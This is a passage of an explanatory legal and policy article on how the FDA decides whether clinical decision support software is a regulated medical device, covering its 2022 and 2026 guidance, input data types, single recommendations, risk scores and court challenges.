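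Most companies would rather not challenge the FDA's reading in court, because lawsuits are slow and expensive and hospitals may hesitate to buy software that the FDA considers illegal. Guidance can therefore work much like a rule, even when its legal basis is doubtful. It also gives limited protection to companies that follow it. If the FDA changes its position, they have a good argument for continuing as before, but no guaranteed right to do so.

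Under the Supreme Court's 1984 *Chevron* decision, courts had to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute that the agency administered. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court overruled *Chevron* and held that courts must use their own judgment about what a statute means.

The end of *Chevron* deference in 2024 matters less for the decision support guidance than it would for a formal regulation. The Supreme Court had already held in 2000, in *Christensen v. Harris County*, that informal documents such as policy statements and enforcement guidelines did not earn that deference. Courts still give the FDA's reading only as much weight as its reasoning deserves. The FDA can still turn that reading into a formal regulation, but it can no longer expect judges to defer to the regulation just because the statute is unclear.

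Courts also consider whether an agency has been consistent, which is a weak point for the FDA. It proposed one reading of criterion 3 in 2019 and adopted a narrower one in 2022. In 2026 it kept its position on urgent decisions but based that position on a different criterion.

In March 2025 a federal judge in Texas struck down an FDA rule on tests that laboratories design and run in-house. Citing *Loper Bright*, the judge independently interpreted the definition of a device in section 201(h) and concluded that these tests are professional services, which the FDA has no authority to regulate as devices. The decision does not apply directly to software sold to hospitals, which is easier to describe as a product, but it shows that the FDA can lose a dispute over that definition.

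A decision to bring excluded software back under device regulation would be easier to defend in court, because Congress explicitly assigned that decision to the Secretary. A judge would mostly ask whether the evidence supported the finding and whether the Secretary had followed the procedure.

### Did the FDA add conditions to the statute?

The argument over the FDA's authority began before the exclusion. The Clinical Decision Support Coalition, an industry group, was formed in 2012, the year after the FDA held a workshop on how to regulate decision support software. According to *Industry group petitions FDA to withdraw CDS guidance* (Al-Faruque, 2023), the group reasoned that if software is transparent enough for doctors to reach their own conclusions, any mistakes they make are a matter for state medical boards. The FDA declined to adopt this policy, so the coalition lobbied Congress,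 and its efforts led to the language in the Cures Act. Its members understandably feel that they know what that language was for, although the legislators who voted for it may have had different aims.

On February 6, 2023, the coalition petitioned the FDA to withdraw the 2022 guidance, which it called an "end run around" the Act. According to MedTech Dive, it wanted the agency to accept that decision support can recommend a single diagnosis or treatment, and that urgency does not automatically make software a device. Bradley Merrill Thompson, the coalition's general counsel, told Al-Faruque that companies faced a conflict between the guidance and the statute. He thought the petition would help companies that followed their own reading of the law show they were acting in good faith.

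The coalition's case is strongest on single recommendations. Criterion 3 refers to "supporting or providing recommendations", and King & Spalding argued that doing so is enough to meet it. Covington thinks the FDA relied heavily on the plural, as if one recommendation were not enough. That would be a weak basis for regulating a product, because plural words in federal statutes generally include the singular unless the context suggests otherwise. The FDA's better argument is that a "directive" is not a recommendation at all, but offering only one option does not by itself turn a suggestion into a directive.

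The FDA has a stronger case on urgent decisions, particularly since 2026. Criterion 3 does not mention time, but criterion 4 requires that the software be intended to enable an independent review, and the FDA can reasonably say that nobody can review the basis for an alert if they have to act on it at once. However, Congress listed the "reasonable opportunity" to review among the factors for reclaiming a function, which suggests it expected some software to meet the four criteria even though its users had little time to check it. Critics can therefore argue that the FDA should deal with dangerous urgent software through an order, with evidence and public comment.

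Senator Bill Cassidy made a broader version of this complaint in a letter to the FDA on April 17, 2024, published by the Senate HELP Committee (2024), which oversees health policy. Cassidy, then the committee's senior Republican and now its chair, accused the agency of ignoring Congress and expanding its authority without showing that the tools were likely to cause serious harm. He asked what evidence it had on automation bias, people's tendency to over-rely on automated suggestions, and whether any adverse event reports supported its concern. He also asked why it had used guidance instead of a formal rule, and how it had considered small medical practices that build their own tools.

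The question about evidence was a good one, because the FDA was asking companies to seek authorization for tools that many of them believed Congress had exempted. But the standard Cassidy quoted, "reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences", applies only when the government brings software that meets the four criteria back under regulation, and the FDA's position was that this software did not meet them. Cassidy, a leading critic of the guidance, also seems to have accepted part of the FDA's reading. He described the exemption as covering software that "supplements and does not direct" a provider's care. The word "direct" does not appear in the exclusion, but his wording is close to the FDA's condition that software must not "replace or direct" a professional's judgment.

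His complaint about procedure applies even more to the 2026 guidance. The FDA had published two drafts before the 2022 version, though it did not seek comments on the stricter text, and it published no draft before the 2026 version. Yet the new version has not provoked a similar backlash, according to Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support*. This suggests that many of the objections in 2022 were mainly to the guidance's content rather than the procedure.

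Barbara Evans, a law professor at the University of Florida, argued in a second petition that the guidance disregarded the First Amendment, which protects free speech (BioWorld's *FDA's guidance for clinical decision support draws second request for withdrawal*). The government cannot normally require a publisher to submit a medical textbook for review, and software that gives a doctor the same information is arguably similar. The comparison is weaker for software that calculates something new about a particular patient.

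Although others in the industry opposed the 2022 version, MedTech Dive reported that Bayesian Health, which makes software for detecting sepsis, and the Mayo Clinic, which was developing algorithms to find heart conditions in electrocardiograms, welcomed its clarity. The new version affected the Mayo Clinic less than most, because software that analyzes an electrocardiogram fails criterion 1 on almost any reading.

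The FDA does not appear to have published a formal answer to the coalition's petition. McCarty (2023) reported in *FDA, industry coalition still at odds over September 2022 CDS final guidance* that the two sides still disagreed that June, and the 2022 guidance stayed in force until January 2026. The revision gave the coalition much of what it wanted on single recommendations, but the agency can withdraw that concession. The FDA changed its position on urgency much less. Its officials now say that an acute care setting does not by itself make software a device, and that a prediction about the next 24 hours does not always fail criterion 4, but that software for a "critical, time-sensitive task or decision" still fails it.

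### The risk of letting unvalidated tools through

The opposite worry is that the FDA has now loosened its policy too far. Gonzalez and Newberger, who had found some of the agency's earlier oversight too conservative, questioned whether it had put innovation ahead of patient safety. They were concerned about software that gives clinicians risk scores or likely diagnoses but hasn't been properly validated. The guidance recommends that makers describe their validation studies so that users can judge the results. But the FDA doesn't have to check those studies before the software goes on sale, so a hospital that buys it must either check them itself or trust the vendor.

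There is little good evidence on how much harm excluded software does. In its 2024 report, the FDA found more benefits than risks across the five kinds of excluded software. For decision support, the report listed only three adverse events, and *FDA recounts problems with CDS, but no denominator offered* (McCarty, 2024) points out that the agency gave no information for calculating a rate. The small number is not very reassuring, because the FDA requires manufacturers to report problems with devices, and this software is not legally a device. A doctor may also never learn that a risk score was wrong. But the same lack of data makes it hard for the FDA to show that its stricter policy prevented much harm.

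In 2026, Scott Gottlieb, who was FDA commissioner when the agency issued its first draft in 2017, proposed a separate legal framework for models that academic medical centers build and use themselves. But the four criteria do not consider who built the software. The FDA's exception for practitioners who write software for their own practice may not cover these models, since a university hospital with thousands of clinicians is very different from a doctor writing an app for a clinic.

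There is a reasonable case for treating these centers separately. They have the records of the patients on whom they will use a model, so they can test it on that population and keep checking it afterwards, whereas a vendor may never have tested its product on similar patients. But a wrong score is just as harmful when the hospital wrote the software, and a center would be judging its own work unless the framework required an outside check. Lawmakers would also have to decide how to treat a center that shares its model with another hospital, since it would then be much more like a manufacturer. The FDA could try parts of this idea through enforcement discretion, but a separate framework with the force of law would probably need an act of Congress.

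## Which patient data the software may use

Criteria 1 and 2 both concern the data a program uses, and the FDA reads them together. Software that analyzes the images, signals or patterns named in criterion 1 remains a device, but software that uses only the "medical information" in criterion 2 may be excluded from the device definition if it also meets criteria 3 and 4. For example, a program that analyzes a scan is a device even if it only suggests that a doctor consider a follow-up visit, whereas one that works from the radiologist's written report of the same scan may be excluded.

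### What the terms mean

Congress did not define these terms in section 520(o), so the working definitions come from the FDA's guidance:

- A medical image comes from an imaging system such as CT, X-ray, ultrasound or MRI, or from someone who took it for a medical purpose, as in dermatology. An ordinary picture also counts if software analyzes it for a medical purpose. At a 2022 webinar, an FDA official gave the example of a smartphone photo of a mole.
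- A signal is typically something that only an instrument can pick up. In a laboratory, it is the electrical or light response that a machine converts into a test result. Elsewhere, it comes from a signal acquisition system, which measures something in, on or outside the body for a medical purpose. One example is the electrodes and electronics that record an electrocardiogram (ECG).
- A pattern is a set of multiple, sequential or repeated measurements. The FDA's examples are an ECG waveform, a run of readings from a continuous glucose monitor and a genetic sequence.
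- Medical information about a patient is the kind of information that clinicians exchange when they discuss a decision, such as symptoms, age, test results and discharge summaries. Criterion 2 also covers general medical information, including clinical guidelines and peer-reviewed studies.

The FDA also reads "acquire, process, or analyze" broadly. Software that sharpens an image, measures a nodule or calculates a heart rate from an ECG waveform fails criterion 1.

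In January 2026 the FDA clarified what counts as a pattern. Measurements taken at separate times, such as routine vital signs at different clinic visits, now "generally do not, by themselves, constitute a pattern", so a program can compare this year's blood pressure reading with last year's. Gonzalez and Newberger thought this was more a clarification than a change, because the 2022 version already recognized a continuum between a single sample and continuous sampling. At the March town hall, an FDA official likewise said the agency's understanding of criterion 1 had not fundamentally changed.

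The change to what counts as medical information matters more. FDA's *Your Clinical Decision Support Software*, a one-page graphic for the 2022 guidance, described it as information "normally communicated between health care professionals", so developers had to guess what clinicians normally discuss. Under the 2026 guidance, information can qualify if "well-understood and accepted sources" support its relevance to patient care and the reader can understand it in context. Whether clinicians commonly discuss it is not decisive. Gonzalez and Newberger considered this reading broader.

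The condition about accepted sources still excludes some data. One of the FDA's examples is a program that drafts a summary and a suggested diagnosis from a radiologist's findings. The program fails criterion 2 if it relies on information that nobody can trace to accepted sources, even though it does not analyze the image.

### Matched examples

The FDA's examples include several pairs of programs that receive similar facts about a patient in different forms. The programs in the middle column can be excluded from the device definition if they also let the clinician check the basis for their recommendations.

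| Subject | Medical information | Image, signal or pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Blood glucose | A laboratory result, used to list next steps for a patient with prediabetes | Continuous monitor readings, used to detect low blood sugar |
| Imaging | A radiologist's report of low bone density, used to list follow-up options | The scan itself, analyzed to find or measure abnormalities |
| Heart rhythm | An ECG report on which a clinician has noted atrial fibrillation, used to list treatments | The ECG waveform, analyzed to detect atrial fibrillation |
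| Cancer genetics | A result from an authorized test for EGFR mutations, used to identify lung cancer drugs | A file of genetic variants from a sequencing machine, used to recommend treatments |
| Hospital care | Daily blood panel results, used to suggest intravenous fluids | Hourly pulse oximetry (blood oxygen) and heart rate, used to warn of deterioration |

For most entries in the middle column, a clinician or an authorized test has already turned the raw data into a finding. The FDA generally accepts another device's results as medical information if the software uses them in a way that device's labeling allows. The EGFR program, for instance, applies the mutation result to the type of lung cancer for which the test was clinically validated. Even a note that authorized image software placed twelve marks on a scan counts as medical information.

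The cancer genetics row shows the effect of input data most clearly, because the FDA objects only to the input of the program that reads the variant file. The glucose and pulse oximetry programs in the last column would be devices whatever data they used, since the FDA also objects to their specific outputs and to the urgency of the decisions they support.

Some examples from January 2026 show the effect of the data by adding one input to an otherwise identical program. The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements against a program that drafts a treatment plan for cognitive impairment from a patient's diagnosis, other illnesses, age, sex and preferences, if only one plan is clinically appropriate. If the program also analyzes PET scans, the FDA actively regulates it. Similarly, a program that recommends an antibiotic becomes actively regulated if it also analyzes spectroscopy data,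 which measure how a sample interacts with light, to diagnose the infection.

### When repeated measurements become a pattern

A Holter monitor is a portable recorder that tracks the heart's electrical activity, usually for a day or more. The FDA considers five consecutive intervals between heartbeats from a Holter monitor to be a pattern, even if software takes them from the patient's medical record. The FDA's reason is that the monitor takes measurements so frequently. Hearts beat about once a second, so the five intervals cover a few seconds of continuous recording. Five blood pressure readings from five annual checkups would generally not be a pattern.

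Making the advice more cautious does not stop the software from being a device. In the FDA's examples, a program that uses the five intervals to diagnose atrial fibrillation is a device, and so is one that only identifies a possible irregularity and recommends follow-up testing.

Daily readings appear to be acceptable. One program that can qualify for the exclusion uses the average daily step count of a patient with chronic lung disease. At the 2022 webinar, an FDA official said that the program that predicts hospitalization for heart failure from daily readings met criteria 1 and 2, though it failed on other grounds. By contrast, hourly readings count as a pattern. The guidance gives no example of readings taken at intervals in between, such as every four or eight hours, which are common for vital signs on hospital wards.

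Frequency does not explain every example. Troponin is a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. According to the FDA, software that uses a series of troponin results over 24 hours to estimate the size of a heart attack analyzes a pattern, while software that interprets a hospital patient's daily blood panel does not. Both use repeated laboratory results, and the FDA does not explain the difference. The reason may be that estimating the size of a heart attack requires tracking how troponin rises and falls, whereas each day's blood panel can be interpreted on its own.

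The troponin example also fits the statute awkwardly. In the text on GovInfo, the exclusion refers to "a signal" from a laboratory test device and mentions a "pattern" only from signal acquisition systems. A company could argue that a series of finished laboratory results is neither such a signal nor such a pattern. The FDA would likely answer that its definition of signal acquisition systems is broad enough to include the collection of blood samples.

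At the 2022 webinar, a participant asked when a series of single results becomes a pattern, noting that the guidance's examples ranged from consecutive heartbeats to hourly readings. Brendan O'Leary, then acting director of the FDA's Digital Health Center of Excellence, replied that there was no single cutoff. He suggested thinking about what clinicians might say in a "hallway conversation". A clinician might well mention that a patient's blood pressure is increasing, but would be less likely to go through hundreds or thousands of readings. The hallway test is still a useful starting point, but it is less authoritative now that the FDA does not treat common discussion as decisive.

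### Does the type of data track the risk?

Suppose a program measures a patch of mild eczema in a photo and lists creams for a dermatologist to consider. It fails criterion 1 because it analyzes a medical image, so it remains a device. One of the FDA's examples is a program that lists treatment options for end-stage kidney disease using a patient's diagnosis, laboratory results and demographics. This program is not a device if it shows how the patient's details match the clinical guidelines, even though a bad recommendation about kidney failure could do far more harm than one about eczema cream.

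The algorithm's sophistication does not change this. O'Leary said in 2022 that even deep neural networks could meet the criteria for exclusion, while a simple formula for measuring the eczema patch would still fail them.

Congress told the government which factors to consider before regulating an excluded function as a device again, and the type of input is not among them. The FDA also left input type out of the possible risk framework for generative AI devices that it released in a discussion paper in August 2026. The FDA's announcement called it a "two-axis framework", and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) describes the axes as how independently a device acts and how serious an incorrect output would be. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that the discussion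 paper does not change any policy. The framework also concerns products that are already devices, so adopting it would not replace criterion 1.

The FDA defends the distinction mainly on historical grounds. Its guidance says that products that analyze images, signals and patterns "have been regulated as devices for many years". At the 2022 webinar, an official explained that the Cures Act had removed certain low-risk software from the definition of a device, much of which the FDA was already leaving alone. On this account, Congress left existing oversight of image and signal software in place. This explains well where the line came from, but it does not show that every new image tool is risky enough to need regulation.

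A better argument is that clinicians cannot readily check raw signals. A doctor can compare a potassium level of 4.0 with a guideline, but cannot tell from a file of genetic variants or a spectroscopy reading whether the software interpreted it correctly. So showing the doctor the raw data would do little to make an independent review possible.

This argument works well for genetic sequences and less well for images. A dermatologist can look at the mole and a cardiologist can read the ECG, and either might find that easier than working out why a program used dozens of entries in a patient's record to rank one treatment above another. Criterion 4 already directly tests whether the clinician can check the basis for the software's recommendations, so criterion 1 is a rough substitute for it. The advantage of criterion 1 is that a maker usually knows what data its product will use long before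 it knows how well clinicians will understand the explanation.

The rule can also discourage makers from using helpful data. If PET scans made the cognitive impairment program more accurate, adding them would still bring it under active regulation, while a less accurate version could be sold without review. Gonzalez and Newberger concluded from the FDA's examples that makers will need to choose their inputs carefully. But an extra input can also introduce errors, which is some reason to review the version that uses it.

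### AI that reads the whole record

A hospital patient's record usually contains notes, laboratory results and specialists' reports, and may also contain scans, heart tracings and hourly readings from bedside monitors. Storing or displaying this data does not generally make software a device, because Congress excluded those functions separately. But an AI model that analyzes the whole record to recommend treatment fails criterion 1 if even one of its inputs is a scan or waveform.

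A language model that analyzes a typed table of hourly vital signs is probably analyzing a pattern, even though its input is text, because the FDA's example of hourly pulse oximetry covers readings from a patient's electronic record. Under a strict interpretation, many AI tools that use full hospital records would be devices for this reason alone, though the FDA has not adopted that interpretation. Tools for outpatient clinics are less likely to be devices on this basis because the new wording allows vital signs from separate visits.

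eCART, software that the FDA has cleared as a device, shows how hard it can be to tell which criterion matters. It scores the risk that an adult on a hospital ward will die or need intensive care, according to its entry in the 510(k) database of Innolitics, a medical software firm. It uses only validated data from the electronic record and produces a score when staff document a vital sign. Its clearance does not establish that those readings are a pattern, because a warning of impending deterioration could also make it a device on grounds of urgency.

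A model that avoids images and patterns can still fail criterion 2 if it relies on data with no accepted medical relevance. Machine learning is useful partly because it finds predictors that nobody had noticed. For example, the hour at which a doctor orders a blood test might help predict whether the patient will recover. That hour probably does not count as medical information for that prediction until accepted sources support the connection.

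A maker can leave the problematic data out, seek authorization, or divide the work between two functions. Since the FDA assesses each function separately, an authorized function could read a scan and write its finding into the record. A second, unregulated function could then use that finding as medical information, as long as it stayed within the uses the FDA had authorized for the first. Dividing the work is harder when a single model takes in both the scan and the notes and produces one recommendation. That model counts as one function because it has a single purpose, so the maker would probably need authorization for all of it, including its analysis of the notes.

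## When a recommendation becomes a directive

Software that uses only ordinary medical information can still be a device because of the output it gives the clinician. Criterion 3 requires the maker to intend the software to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional. This is the closest US law comes to a test of whether software "only informs" a decision. Under the FDA's interpretation, software can meet the criterion if it informs or influences a decision, but not if it replaces or directs the professional's judgment or gives "a specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive".

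A directive is an instruction, such as telling a doctor to start a drug. A "specific output" is broader, because a diagnosis or a percentage can be specific without being an instruction. Most disputes about criterion 3 are about outputs like these.

### What counts as a recommendation

The FDA's guidance gives many examples that meet criterion 3:

- Order sets are prepared groups of tests and treatments for a clinician to choose from, such as the standard orders for admitting a patient to critical care.
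- Interaction warnings tell a clinician that two drugs are unsafe together, or that a patient with asthma should not take a certain type of beta-blocker.
- Reminders and flags point out that a patient is due for breast cancer screening, or has low potassium when a doctor prescribes the heart drug digoxin.
- Lists of options might show the cholesterol drugs that suit a patient's test results.
- Ranked lists do the same in order of priority, for example with treatments for glaucoma.

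Some of the accepted programs come close to giving a single answer. An alert about a duplicate test advises the clinician to cancel the order. An allergy program picks the drug class likely to work best for the patient, then lists the medicines in it. In January 2026 the FDA added a program that identifies patients in the group for which the agency approved a particular chemotherapy drug. An official confirmed at the March town hall that this program meets the first three criteria.

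The chemotherapy program is hard to tell apart from a program that recommends a specific antibiotic and fails criterion 3, because both name one drug for one patient. The likely difference is that the chemotherapy program only reports that the patient matches the drug's label, and the patient might match several other labels. But a clinician who sees one match could easily take it as a suggestion, and a company could reword many recommendations as statements of eligibility.

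Software that produces a list can meet criterion 3 and still be a device because it fails other criteria. The FDA regulates a program that decides from an image whether a skin lesion is malignant, and says it fails criteria 1, 2 and 3. The FDA also regulates a program that ranks the possible diagnoses for an abnormality in an image, but says it fails only criteria 1 and 2.

Software can fail criterion 3 even if a clinician is asked to review its output. One of the regulated programs drafts a radiation therapy plan "for review by an HCP" (a health care professional), and the FDA still considers the plan a specific treatment directive.

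### Single answers before and after 2026

The 2022 guidance was strict about single answers. According to the transcript in Innolitics' *2017 FDA Guidance* (2022), software failed criterion 3 if it gave a specific course of treatment, a specific follow-up instruction or a treatment plan for a particular patient. It failed even if it only stated that a patient "may exhibit signs" of a disease or gave a risk score or probability for a specific disease.

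In January 2026 the FDA deleted the statement about signs and risk scores, along with a passage that contrasted single answers with lists. It added a policy of enforcement discretion for software that gives a single output, provided that "only one option is clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other criteria. An official at the FDA's town hall worded the condition slightly differently for risk scores, saying the policy applies where a single score is clinically appropriate.

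The FDA still holds that software giving a single output does not meet criterion 3. The guidance gives seven examples of programs that qualify for the policy, and the FDA's town hall slides describe each one as meeting "all criteria except for Criterion 3", so all seven are still legally devices. Some summaries of the guidance obscure this. Snell & Wilmer's *FDA Issues Key Updates to CDS Software Guidance*, for example, says that single recommendations "can still fall outside FDA's device oversight". That is true in practice while the policy lasts, but the summary also describes the guidance as reversing the FDA's earlier presumption, when the agency's reading of the statute has not changed.

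The distinction matters to a company planning years ahead. Danzis and Dworkin (2026), in *What FDA Guidance Means For The Future Of Health Software*, question whether the policy will last from one administration to the next. Makary, who announced it, no longer runs the FDA, and by August Kyle Diamantas was acting commissioner. The policy is still in force, but any later commissioner could withdraw it by revising the guidance.

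Gonzalez and Newberger noted that enforcement discretion lets the agency change course, which may well be why the FDA preferred it to a broader reading of criterion 3. Under that reading, a single-answer program that met the other criteria would no longer be a device. To regulate a dangerous program of this kind, the FDA would have to narrow its reading again or get a formal order based on evidence of likely serious harm. Under the current policy, it can act against a single harmful product without doing either.

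### When is only one option appropriate?

The FDA has not explained how a developer should decide whether only one option is clinically appropriate. Covington and National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) both point out this gap, as do Danzis and Dworkin.

One of the seven examples, a program that suggests diagnoses based on symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values, comes close to providing a test. The program may show several possibilities, or just one "when alternative diagnoses are highly improbable". This suggests that the condition applies to each patient separately, so the same program could show one diagnosis for one patient and several for another.

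Another example supports reading "only one option" as one option for a given patient. A program for chronic low back pain assigns each patient to a single care pathway, such as conservative treatment or referral to a spine surgeon. The program has at least two pathways, so "only one option" can't refer to the total number it offers.

It is harder to tell how the FDA's wording applies to the antibiotic program, which recommends a specific drug based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotic use. Doctors can often choose among several reasonable antibiotics. A strict reading would require the program to show all of them, while a looser reading would let it always show only the best one. The FDA does not say which reading it intends.

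The guidance's examples of regulated software do not settle this either, because every program that fails criterion 3 also analyzes excluded data or supports an urgent decision. None of them is regulated only because it shows one option when two are reasonable, which is the one situation where criterion 3 still makes a practical difference to otherwise acceptable single-answer software.

### One heart risk score in three versions

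The FDA's first example under the policy is a program that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events. It uses weight, smoking history, blood pressure, and a blood test for BNP, a hormone the heart releases under strain. These are ordinary medical facts from separate measurements, so the program meets criteria 1 and 2. It fails criterion 3 because it produces a single score. If it also lets the clinician review the basis for the score, it meets criterion 4, and the FDA does not enforce its device requirements for the program.

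In the second version, the program also uses data on genetic variants that have no established relevance to the prediction. According to the town hall slides, this version fails criteria 1 and 2. It fails the first because the FDA treats a set of genetic variants as a pattern, and the second because data without accepted relevance does not count as medical information.

A program that uses genetic information can still qualify for the full exclusion. One example uses a patient's BRCA1 status, family history and past mammogram results to recommend that the clinician consider more frequent mammograms or an additional ultrasound. The link between BRCA1 and breast cancer is well established, and the program takes the patient's status from the medical record instead of working it out from a genetic sequence.

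The third version uses the original four inputs but predicts an event in the next 24 hours. It fails criterion 4 because the FDA thinks the clinician would not have enough time to check the basis for the prediction.

Gonzalez and Newberger noted that the FDA has not said how far ahead a program must predict to qualify for the policy. In its other examples, the FDA accepts a program that estimates the risk of death 90 days after a lung transplant and regulates one that predicts hospitalization for heart failure, but it gives no time frame for the second. A score for the next week or month could be accepted or regulated. Its maker would do best to ask how soon a clinician would have to act on the score, since that urgency is why the FDA objects to the 24-hour version.

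All three versions give the doctor one number and no instructions for acting on it. They are equally directive, but the FDA regulates only two of them. For a risk score, criterion 3 now determines whether the software is legally a device, while the other criteria largely determine whether the FDA regulates it.

### What brings the other programs under regulation

The other examples follow a similar pattern. The table shows four of them, with the criterion that the town hall slides cite for each change.

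| Program the FDA leaves alone | Change that brings it under regulation | Criterion it then fails |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends a specific antibiotic | Also analyzes spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection | 1 |
| Assigns a patient with chronic low back pain to one care pathway | Recommends care for acute back pain after an injury or in another emergency | 4 |
| Estimates the risk of death and complications 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death during surgery or the hospital stay from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate care | 4 |
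| The same lung transplant program | Adds images, genomic data or other sources that are not well accepted for this use | 1 and 2 |
| Suggests one or more diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values | Establishes a definitive diagnosis from images, waveforms or other signals | 1, and it directs the professional's judgment |

Both versions of the back pain program recommend a care pathway. They differ only in urgency, because a patient with an injury may need treatment immediately. The transplant program helps a doctor and patient plan for an operation, whereas its regulated counterpart alerts staff that a patient may be about to die.

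The slides may not list every problem with a program. They cite only criterion 4 for the program that predicts death in the hospital, but the program's near real-time measurements seem much like the streaming data that fail criterion 1. If the maker gave clinicians more time to decide but kept the same data, the FDA could still object.

Only the change to the diagnosis program makes the output more directive. The original program suggests a diagnosis that the clinician should review, revise and finalize, while the regulated version is meant to establish the diagnosis itself. That is a real difference in purpose, but a doctor who reads that every alternative is highly improbable may not feel much freer to disagree than one who reads a definitive diagnosis.

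### Is a list less directive than a single answer?

In 2022 the FDA explained why it treated lists and single answers differently. It reasoned that criterion 3 covers software that supports a professional's judgment but not software that replaces it. This is a reasonable reading of the statute, because a person can weigh and reject a recommendation, and software meant to make the decision for the doctor does more than recommend.

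The FDA then argued that automation bias is more likely when software gives a single answer than when it gives a list. A doctor who sees one answer may accept it without looking for other information, while a doctor who sees several options has to compare them. The FDA was inconsistent about how sure it was of this. Innolitics' transcript shows that the FDA first wrote in the guidance that the bias "may be more likely" with a single answer, then dropped the "may" in the next sentence. Researchers could test the claim by giving clinicians the same wrong suggestion, sometimes alone and sometimes in a list, and counting how often they followed it.

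The FDA concluded that software directs the doctor if it gives a single answer, but only supports the doctor's decision if it gives a list. This does not quite follow, even if doctors rely more on single answers, because Criterion 3 concerns what the maker intends, and a maker can sincerely intend a single suggestion as something for the doctor to consider. The FDA would need to argue that a maker who knows doctors will follow a single answer uncritically must intend that result.

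The 2026 guidance still says that a specific output fails criterion 3, but it no longer explains why one option is more directive than three. The FDA removed the comparison between single answers and lists, and it now discusses automation bias under criterion 4, mainly in connection with urgent decisions.

Ranked lists are a difficult case for the FDA's distinction. Suppose a program ranks five glaucoma treatments, and doctors choose the top one for 95 out of 100 patients. That is fine if the top treatment is right for all 95. But if it is right for only 80 of the 100, doctors have followed bad advice at least 15 times, and listing four alternatives has done little to protect their judgment. The FDA's rule does not depend on how often doctors reject the top treatment when it is wrong, though that is the important figure.

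The list still has advantages. If the patient is allergic to the first drug, the doctor can see what to consider next. The list also shows that the software found more than one reasonable treatment, which a single answer would hide. These advantages are probably greatest for a doctor working outside their specialty. A glaucoma specialist already knows the other treatments and gains little from the list.

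The opposite problem is a list with options that nobody should choose. According to Danzis and Dworkin, critics of the 2022 guidance argued that it forced developers to build "artificial choice" into their products even when clinical guidelines clearly favored one option. A company whose program had found the one suitable drug could add two weaker ones to qualify for the exclusion. The doctor would gain no useful choice and might assume that all three drugs were acceptable, so a rule meant to protect the doctor's judgment would make the information worse.

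The 2026 policy addresses much of this problem. It allows a program to show one option when only one is appropriate, but it does not cover a program that omits other appropriate options. This distinction is better than counting the items on the screen, because omitting a reasonable alternative takes a choice away from the doctor.

Companies still have some reason to add unnecessary options. A list can put software outside the definition of a device, while a single answer leaves it dependent on the FDA's discretion. A company that worries about a change of policy might therefore prefer a list even when the extra options are poor. The FDA's recommendations under criterion 4 partly address this. They say the maker should show the clinician the basis for the ranking, including how strong the evidence is, so the clinician could see when an option is weak.

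### Risk scores and the 2026 discussion paper

The argument about lists does not work well for risk scores, because a score is not one option among several. A program that estimates a patient's risk of a heart attack at 12% has not left out any treatments, and adding more percentages would not give the doctor more freedom. The doctor still has to decide whether 12% is high enough to justify a drug.

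Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* describes four levels of activity in the FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices: non-directive information, information that directs an action, software that acts under a professional's supervision, and software that acts alone. The FDA used a cardiovascular risk score as an example of non-directive information. A strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care is an example of information that directs an action.

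This seems to conflict with the FDA's position that a risk score fails criterion 3. The two can be reconciled, because the guidance rules out a specific "output or directive", and a score could be a specific output without being a directive. But that makes the FDA's reading of criterion 3 look weaker, because if a score does not direct anyone, it is hard to see why it doesn't count as supporting a recommendation. Arnold &amp; Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) cautions that the paper's framework and the decision support criteria do not match exactly. Still, a company challenging the FDA's treatment of risk scores could quote the agency's own example.

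The paper also suggests that directiveness may be a matter of degree, according to Arnold & Porter. Risk scores fit this description well. A bare percentage leaves the decision open, a red "high risk" label pushes the doctor toward treatment, and a message to start a drug above a certain score is an instruction. The decision support guidance includes a regulated example of this last kind, which estimates how likely a patient is to have digoxin poisoning and indicates an antidote for those at high risk. The FDA says this software fails criteria 3 and 4.

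Cautious wording may do little to keep an output from counting as a directive. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports that, under the FDA paper's approach, adding "talk to your doctor" would not make an output less directive. In the decision support guidance, the program that only flags a possible irregularity in Holter data fails criterion 3 as well as criteria 1 and 2. That program does little more than say a patient "may exhibit signs" of a condition. So although the FDA deleted that phrase from the text, it seems to have kept some of its old position in the examples.

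### Could unvalidated risk scores reach patients?

Gonzalez and Newberger's worry about poorly validated software applies to risk scores, because a maker that qualifies for the new policy can sell one without showing the FDA any evidence that it is accurate.

Makary defended the policy by arguing that the FDA should stop hindering decision support tools that doctors find useful, according to National Law Review. The same article reports that former commissioner Scott Gottlieb and others feared the 2022 guidance would lead developers to deliberately limit their products' capabilities to avoid the cost and uncertainty of device regulation. If so, the strict policy also posed risks for patients, because a doctor might get a less helpful program or none at all.

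The policy also has conditions that should exclude some bad scores. The inputs must have accepted relevance to patient care. To meet criterion 4, a maker should also describe its validation, including any groups of patients for whom the software may work poorly. A maker with no validation to describe would have trouble showing that a clinician could review the basis for its score, and the FDA could then treat the product as an ordinary regulated device.

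This is a fair answer to the worry about completely untested scores, but a weaker one for scores that makers have tested badly. A formula can use accepted inputs, such as weight, smoking, blood pressure and BNP, and still be inaccurate because it counts one of them too heavily or works only for patients like those in the original study. Doctors' opinions can't replace good validation, since doctors can find a score useful without knowing that it is wrong.

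A risk score is also harder to check than most recommendations. A doctor can compare a suggested antibiotic with a guideline, but cannot tell from one patient whether a 12% risk of heart attack should have been 6%. Whether or not the patient has a heart attack, the outcome is consistent with both figures. The error shows up only when someone compares predictions with outcomes across many patients. A hospital could do this with its own records, but the FDA's policy does not require it to.

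## Whether the clinician can check the software's reasoning

Congress wrote criterion 4 to limit how much clinicians have to trust software without checking it. The maker must intend the software to let a professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them. The test is the maker's intent, but the maker must still give clinicians something they could realistically check.

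### What the maker should disclose

The FDA recommends that the software or its labeling include:

- the product's purpose, the professionals who should use it and the patients it is for
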